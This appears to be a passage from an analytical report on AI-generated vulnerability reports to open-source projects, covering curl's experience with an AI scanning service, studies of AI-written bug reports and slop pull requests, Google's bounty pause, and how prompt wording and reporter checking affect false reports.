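At curl's request, Anthropic scanned the project with OSS-Scanner, a free service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On November 5, the service sent curl a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs. The maintainers accepted 5 of the 45 as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be "just bugs", and decided that 3 weren't bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability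 it warned about. The maintainers hadn't yet examined the other 23 findings when Stenberg (2026) published these results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

The same 45 findings therefore have a precision of 91% if any real defect counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities count. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

The next table compares the scan with other reports to curl. The middle column combines two averages that Stenberg gave at different times, and its last figure is the remainder after subtracting both.

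| Maintainers' verdict | All reports, 2019 to 2023 | Ordinary reports, 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | About 15% | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 19% | About 43% | 80% |
| Neither | 66% | About 42% | 9% |

The 42% is hard to reconcile with the statement that reports are typically accurate. Part of it may be slop from January and February, if the average of 43% covers those months, and part may be duplicates, which can be correct and still add nothing. Duplicates have become common because several people run similar tools on the same code. Stenberg mentioned in *Daniel's week* (April 11, 2026) that other reports turned out to be problems of unclear documentation. The figures support his claim that invented flaws have become rare, but because he hasn't published a breakdown, they don't show that nearly every report describes a real defect.

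The 80% for OSS-Scanner may also make the tool look worse than it is. It rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity and one as medium, so it didn't exaggerate their severity the way reporters had in the bounty years. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and they might have accepted some of the 36 under the old standard. They sometimes change their minds about whether a flaw is a vulnerability. In *Daniel's week* (April 18, 2026), Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability one Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was just a bug.

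Precision also depends on the code. As a project fixes its flaws, a larger share of what remains will be harmless, so even an unchanged tool will become less precise. An audit in June gave a similar result to the November scan, although a professional ran it. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. The maintainers had accepted one of them as a vulnerability by the time of *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026).

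### What each kind of report costs

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that a report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl. In his slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) put the time at "hours to days per issue" and said that better reports take longer. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the later one may include time spent waiting for replies. He has never timed reports of invented flaws and exaggerated bugs separately.

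Exaggerated reports plausibly take longer to assess than fabricated ones. A single search of the source code shows that the function in the HTTP/3 report doesn't exist. When a report describes a real bug and includes a working test, the maintainers have to work out whether any application uses curl in a way that triggers the bug and whether an attacker would gain anything. If they decide that it's harmless, they still have to fix it, though the fix is usually quick.

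Accepting a trivial bug as a vulnerability to avoid an argument would create more work, because the team would have to write an advisory and everyone who distributes curl would have to respond to it. The team also can't dismiss every low-severity report, because a reporter can appeal through the CVE programme, and if the flaw is a real vulnerability, someone else will issue the CVE number.

The number of reports adds more to the workload than the time each one takes. At two reports a week, the 2025 estimate comes to between 3 and 24 hours a week. At ten a day, even the low estimate of 1.5 hours per report comes to 15 hours a day. In April, Stenberg was already spending hours every day on reports, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). Reports cost very little to produce. One of Stenberg's October slides quotes Contrast Security, a software company, on a scan that cost $315 in fees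 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour.

However, the maintainers now get more from the time they spend on reports. Investigating an invented flaw does nothing for curl, whereas 41 of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing. Even so, 11 of the reported bugs were still waiting for a fix on November 18, and Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the programme if the findings remained so trivial. Most of the findings described problems that no user had ever run into, and time spent on them can't go to problems that users do have.

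### Possible reasons for the change

When a reader asked why the reports had suddenly improved in March, Stenberg (as bagder) replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying for reports a month earlier, and different people may also have been sending them.

The end of the payments could explain why slop declined, since it removed the reward for speculative reports, but not why so many more reports described real flaws. Payments also seem neither sufficient nor necessary to cause a flood of reports. HackerOne's figures for the last year of curl's bounty showed no meaningful rise in reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, and at FOSDEM somebody from a project that had never paid them described a 600% increase.

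Better tools could explain both the decline in slop and the rise in real findings. An agent that can build curl and run a test is less likely to report a crash that never happened, and Stenberg lists working tests among the main improvements. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him in April that they were seeing the same trend, and that timing also fits a change in tools. But skilled researchers and companies with their own scanning systems may also have replaced the people who used to paste a chatbot's answer into a form. Stenberg hasn't published figures on who sends the reports, so readers can't tell from his record how much of the change is due to better models and how much to more careful users.

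The record contains even less information about how the question was worded. Reporters rarely name the model they used, let alone the prompt. At FOSDEM, Stenberg said that many people believe ChatGPT will find a security problem if they ask it to, and that it will also make the problem sound horrible on request. That would be a question that presupposes a bug, followed by a request to exaggerate. The HTTP/3 report could plausibly have started this way, but the sender could equally have asked for a convincing fake. Even for OSS-Scanner, Stenberg didn't know which model Anthropic had used, and he doesn't describe its instructions.

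The record makes it doubtful that questions presupposing a bug are enough to produce slop. Nothing suggests that people stopped asking them in the spring of 2026, and in its own search that year Anthropic told the model to find a vulnerability. If the questions stayed much the same while the invented flaws disappeared, something else must have determined whether the questions led to slop. The wording could still contribute to the newer problem, since a tool told to look for vulnerabilities may be more likely to describe any bug it finds as one.

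The maintainers also see only what people choose to send them. These figures leave out cases where a model finds nothing or its user files a bug through the ordinary tracker, so they can't show how often a model correctly reports that the code is sound.

Other projects may have different results. Experts have examined curl's code for decades, so easy flaws are probably rarer there than in most software, and HackerOne's comparison suggests that curl attracted more bogus reports than similar projects. To learn how the wording of prompts affects the reports, curl's maintainers would need to know which prompts were used. Reporters may not disclose them truthfully, given how quickly they stopped admitting that they had used AI.

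## Counts and surveys of AI-written reports across open-source projects

Other open-source projects had the same trouble with AI-written reports as curl, and some saw the same improvement in the spring of 2026. But in October 2026, when invented flaws had practically disappeared at curl, Google closed part of its bug bounty for open-source software because most of the automated reports it received were invalid.

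### Warnings in 2024 and "real reports" in 2026

In December 2024, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation warned of a "new era of slop security reports". *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) summarises him as saying that the reports seemed credible and maintainers had to work hard to refute them. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, quotes him as saying that wasting volunteers' time is "the surest way to burn out maintainers".

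The maintainers of Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, made a similar complaint in February 2026. But a month later, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, told the news site The Register that low-quality AI submissions had given way to "real reports". According to unsigned notes in Samsen Knowledge's *AI-generated security reports have shifted from spam to credible flood*, a maintainer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, described the same change within days. The notes give the volume as 5 to 10 reports a day in early April, up from 2 or 3 a week two years earlier.

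These are the impressions of a few maintainers of very well-known software. A count across many projects is a better test of whether curl is typical.

### A count of 120,918 bug reports

Liu and colleagues collected the bug reports that 101 projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They drew 100 at random from 376 popular GitHub projects and added the Linux kernel. A language model, GLM 5.3, read each report and its discussion, then labelled how AI was involved and what the maintainers decided. A second model repeated the labelling, and three people settled the cases where the labels differed.

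- In 396 AI-discovered reports, AI noticed the bug first.
- In 2,508 AI-assisted reports, a person ran into the bug and AI helped to diagnose it, reproduce it or write it up.
- In 96 suspected reports, a maintainer thought AI had written the text but nobody confirmed it.
- The other 117,918 reports contained no sign of AI.

This method finds AI use only when somebody mentions it. People who hide their use of AI are counted in the last group, and if they also send the worst reports, the comparison makes AI-written reports look better than they are. The reports also come from public trackers, but people usually report vulnerabilities in private. Most therefore describe ordinary bugs, so the study can test curl's general trend but not its figures for vulnerabilities.

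| Group | Confirmed | Rejected | No clear verdict | Confirmed, among reports with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 26% | 12% | 62% | 68% |
| AI-assisted | 32% | 21% | 47% | 61% |
| Suspected | 23% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| No sign of AI | 29% | 28% | 43% | 51% |

The groups come from different projects and dates, so AI's apparent advantage in the last column may not be real. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, the confirmed share was essentially the same for the three AI groups together as for other reports (0.4 percentage points lower). For AI-discovered reports alone, it was 3.7 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3 points lower to 6.3 points higher.

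Maintainers confirmed 101 of the 396 AI-discovered reports, rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. Because so many are undecided, the true precision could be anywhere from 26%, if none of those reports are valid, to 88%, if all of them are.

The trend over time is similar to curl's. Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the confirmed share rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter after adjusting for the project and the role AI played. But the share without a verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so part of the improvement could come from maintainers leaving harder cases undecided.

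The total number of reports in these trackers stayed roughly level, while the AI-involved share grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. The total may have stayed level partly because Liu and colleagues left out projects with more than 4,000 issues over the period, which would exclude any project that had received a very large number of AI reports.

The rejected reports contained both kinds of over-reporting. About a quarter of the rejected AI-involved reports described behaviour that the project intended, and 23% were out of scope. Incorrect claims were 14 points more common among rejected AI-discovered reports than among other rejected reports, though with 48 reports that is a difference of about seven. For one of them, Argus Security used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to examine Browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser. The report claimed that an attacker could choose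 the address from which the program fetched data, but the address was a constant in the code, so an attacker could not change it.

### Ignored reports and extra work

Maintainers mostly ignored the AI-discovered reports. Fewer than a fifth received a reply within 30 days. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a suspicion about the code when no user has run into a problem and nobody is available to answer questions.

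AI-assisted reports made more work for maintainers, who took 0.46 more actions per report, such as testing the bug or reading the relevant code, than they did for other reports from the same project and quarter. They also asked for more information, even though the AI-assisted reports were more complete. Liu and colleagues think the maintainers were trying to separate what the reporter had seen from what the AI had guessed.

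A security team can't ignore reports, because any of them could describe a serious flaw. The same number of false reports therefore makes much more work for a security team than for the people who run an ordinary bug tracker.

### Why HackerOne reports fail

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, studied 9,942 published reports from HackerOne, of which 8,542 were valid and 1,400 were not. The 14% rejection rate is weak evidence of the share of invalid reports that programmes receive, because publication is voluntary. At curl, most reports were invalid even before AI became common.

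Zheng and colleagues identified the reasons for rejection in one category, reports that a system reveals private information. Many of the reasons concern observations that are true but harmless, such as a version number that is already public, a password used only for testing, or behaviour that the owner chose deliberately. Zheng and colleagues didn't publish how common each reason was or identify which reports AI had written, but the list shows that exaggerating harmless findings isn't unique to AI.

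They also tested whether models could screen reports. GPT-5 classified each report as valid or invalid from its text alone. It accepted 91% of the valid reports but also 72% of the invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −1.0. At these rates, if 15% of a project's reports were valid, only 18% of the reports GPT-5 accepted would be valid. Without the source code, GPT-5 could judge little more than whether a report sounded right, as slop reports do.

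GPT-5 did much better when shown similar past reports and the reasons any were rejected. In the private-information category, the share of invalid reports it rejected rose from 29% to 86%, and it still accepted 89% of the valid ones. Some of the gain may come from recognising repeats, since in one example the retrieved report described the same flaw as the new one.

Human verdicts are imperfect too. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. This might be favouritism, but similar reports can deserve different verdicts. In one pair, the same weakness affected a web application and the Kubernetes website, and the Kubernetes reviewers rejected the report because an attacker could do nothing sensitive there.

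### Slop in proposed code changes

Some widely quoted figures on AI slop are for pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), not bug reports. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that respondents estimated about a quarter of pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third.

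Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers were most worried about burnout when asked about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects ranked code quality first.

The quarter is an average of respondents' estimates, not a count. The Linux Foundation invited contributors whether or not they used AI, but the questionnaire took 15 to 20 minutes, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to finish it. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, funded the work (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). It's also unclear what respondents were estimating. If the category was "low-quality or AI-generated", as Zorz describes it, it includes good changes written with AI, which aren't slop.

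In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests described as slop in their title or label. They found 1,786 in only 76 repositories, and two of those had 42% of the total. The count is a minimum, because most maintainers close a bad pull request without labelling it.

The monthly number of pull requests labelled as slop rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and was still 335 in July. Slop in pull requests was apparently growing while curl's slop reports were disappearing, though some of the growth may only reflect more projects starting to use the label.

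### Google's pause

Google launched its bounty for flaws in its own open-source software in 2022. It covers projects such as the programming language Go. Under the rules that Google published before the pause, a flaw in the software itself earned between $101 and $7,500. (Flaws that let an attacker tamper with how Google builds or distributes software earned more.)

*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the program's rules page now reads, "as of October 1, 2026, we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities". Google therefore stopped taking these reports, not just paying for them. It blamed a large increase in automated reports and said that the "vast majority" of them were invalid. Google still accepts reports about building and distribution, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

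Google published no counts and didn't define "valid", but its rules require a flaw to affect users' data substantially, so a correct report of a harmless bug wouldn't qualify. Google had already complained in March about a surge in AI-generated reports, as Keverenge (2026) describes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes, such as buffer overflows, in code that never runs or where an attacker would gain little. Google didn't publish how many reports were of each kind.

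### Why the accounts differ

| Source | Reports or changes covered | Payment | What counts as bad | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Public bug reports with AI involvement | Rare | The maintainer rejects the bug | 39% of those with a verdict |
| Zheng and colleagues | Published HackerOne reports, with or without AI | Common | The reviewer sees nothing that needs a security fix | 14% |
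| Linux Foundation survey | Pull requests | Rare | The respondent's own judgement | About 25% |
| Raskin and colleagues | Pull requests in 10,000 repositories | Rare | A title or label calls it slop | 1,786 in total |
| Google | Automated reports to its bounty | Up to $7,500 | The report fails Google's rules | "Vast majority" |

Differing definitions may explain much of the apparent conflict between Google and curl. Most of the findings from Anthropic's scan of curl were real defects, but few were vulnerabilities. If Google had received the same findings, it could truthfully have called the vast majority invalid, even as Stenberg said that slop had gone. But in March Google also complained of invented triggers, and it didn't say in its October statement whether these had stopped.

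The projects also differ in payment, as Google was still paying in September 2026 and curl had stopped in January. The date of an account matters most in early 2026, when AI tools were changing so quickly that a complaint from February and a compliment from April can both be accurate. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* gives a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. But the date can't explain why Google and Stenberg disagreed in the same month.

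Projects also attract different people. Someone who studies the Linux kernel closely enough to write a report probably knows more about security than the average person who sends a first pull request to a popular Python library. This is a guess, because none of these sources records the sender's skill.

Curl's improvement therefore looks typical of a few heavily examined infrastructure projects, and the count of public bug reports is consistent with this. The improvement isn't representative of open-source software as a whole.

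### Rules for reporters and their effects

About a third of the projects in the Linux Foundation survey have a formal policy that allows AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth ban them. Projects with policies mostly ask people to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for checking the result. The Linux kernel project, for example, asks for an "Assisted-by:" line that names the tool and model.

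Projects can easily ask contributors to disclose AI use, but enforcing this is hard. About one in five contributors in the survey said they never mention AI. Raskin and colleagues report that among pull requests that maintainers called slop, only 14% of authors had disclosed AI use, although not every project had asked them to.

Projects that receive vulnerability reports increasingly ask for proof. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that hosts cloud software, tells people to have their agents write and test a complete demonstration of the attack. It also says their scanners should read the project's threat model, which lists the attacks the project tries to prevent, to help filter out harmless bugs.

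Before the pause, Google tried requiring proof. Its older rules already asked for a demonstration that its engineers could build and run. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google began to require stronger evidence for some reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for testing open-source programs with huge numbers of generated inputs. Six months later, most automated submissions were still invalid. The stricter rule evidently didn't solve the problem, but it covered only some reports, and nobody knows how many invalid reports Google would have received without it.

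Among the tests attached to bug reports, Liu and colleagues found 34 that reporters said AI had written. Maintainers rejected 8 of these (24%), compared with 5% of other tests.

Liu and colleagues also tested their own advice by sending projects 53 reports of AI-found bugs. A person reran each test on the latest version, a colleague looked for misuse of the software, and the sender answered the maintainers' questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 14.

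Liu and colleagues' comparison of that 70% with the 26% for AI-discovered reports in their main data is unfair, because all 53 bugs came from fuzzing (feeding a program generated inputs until something goes wrong), so each report began with an observed failure. Only 4% of the AI-discovered reports in the main data came from fuzzing, while half came from reading source code. A better baseline is the 73% of decided fuzzing reports, human and AI, that maintainers confirmed. The trial's equivalent figure was 95%, so the checks may well have helped, but by much less than the comparison with 26% suggests.

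### How much presupposing questions contribute

A false report reaches a maintainer only after someone asks a model about code that has no bug, the model describes one, and the person submits it.

false reports = requests about sound code × false-positive rate × share of false findings that people send

The wording of the question mainly affects the false-positive rate. People make more requests and send a larger share of the findings when reports are easy to write and earn payment, while checking lowers that share. Shahriar and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 85% when they asked models to identify violations and 65% when they asked a neutral question. If people made 10,000 requests about sound code and sent 5% of the false findings (both numbers are invented), they would send 425 false reports at the first rate and 325 at the second.

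| Change | Requests | False-positive rate | Share sent | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 85% | 5% | 425 |
| Neutral question | 10,000 | 65% | 5% | 325 |
| Half as many requests | 5,000 | 85% | 5% | 213 |
| Senders check and drop nine in ten false findings | 10,000 | 85% | 0.5% | 43 |

The neutral question removes 24% of the false reports, halving the requests removes 50%, and checking removes 90%. Each figure is the reduction from changing one factor while the others stay the same. The figures add up to more than 100% because the factors multiply, so the total number of false reports can't be divided among the causes.

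The experiments suggest that changing the wording of the prompt would reduce errors by roughly a quarter to a third on average. The lower figure comes from Shahriar and colleagues, and the upper one from Farrag's test of newer models, where asking only for a verdict, without an explanation and a fix, removed 34% of the false rejections. The reduction varies widely between models. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, it would be 57% for DeepSeek V3.1 but only 8% for GPT-5.2.

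None of these experiments compared "find the vulnerability" with a neutral question in an agent that can run code, though many people now use such agents to search for bugs. The real figure could be lower, because running the code exposes some false findings. It could also be higher if reporters' prompts are more slanted than researchers' prompts, for example if they ask for a critical flaw that will earn a bounty.

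Cyber Daily's *AI revolution* (2026) quotes figures from GitHub, where reported vulnerabilities quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. The number of reporters more than doubled, so at least as much of the growth came from new reporters as from more reports per person. Prompt wording is therefore a poor explanation for the growth.

In the study of 101 projects, AI-involved reports were more complete than the others and longer, with a median of 2,573 characters against 1,636. AI help with the writing had no clear connection with whether maintainers confirmed the bug, but the odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high for reports where AI helped reproduce the failure. People who reproduce a failure may also be more careful in other ways, so the reproduction itself may explain only part of the difference.

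People also submit slop in pull requests, which rarely earn money. This is further evidence that payment isn't a necessary cause, though it may still make the problem worse. According to InfoWorld, Node.js lost its funding for rewards in 2026 but still accepts reports through HackerOne. Comparing the reports it received before and after the change could help show whether payment has an effect.

Failure to check is the strongest explanation, at least for invented flaws. Whoever sent Google an impossible trigger either never tried it or didn't care that it failed. The same is true of anyone who sends a maintainer an invented flaw, however they worded the prompt. This argument doesn't extend to harmless bugs that people report as vulnerabilities. Testing often confirms that those bugs exist, and nobody has measured whether a question that presupposes a bug makes a model more likely to exaggerate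 them.

### Data that would settle it

To study how a prompt's wording affects reporting, researchers would need both the prompts that led to reports and the prompts that didn't. AI companies hold both. They could sample requests that ask a model to look for flaws, sort them by wording, and count how often the answer names a flaw. But they usually can't tell whether the code was sound or whether the user sent the finding to anyone.

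An experiment would be more convincing. A scanning service such as Anthropic's OSS-Scanner could randomly assign each file a question that presupposes a bug or a neutral one, with everything else the same. Reviewers who didn't know the wording would then sort the findings into vulnerabilities, harmless bugs, duplicates and invented bugs. If one wording had a precision of 50% and the other 40%, about 385 findings from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The service would also have to record the number of findings per file, because a prompt that produces twice as many reports at the same precision also produces twice as many false ones.

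That would measure the effect of wording in a professional system, whose users probably check more than people who send slop do. To cover those people, a bounty platform could give a random half of its new reporters a tool that reruns their test before they submit. The difference in false reports between the two halves would show how much of the problem comes from senders who don't check.
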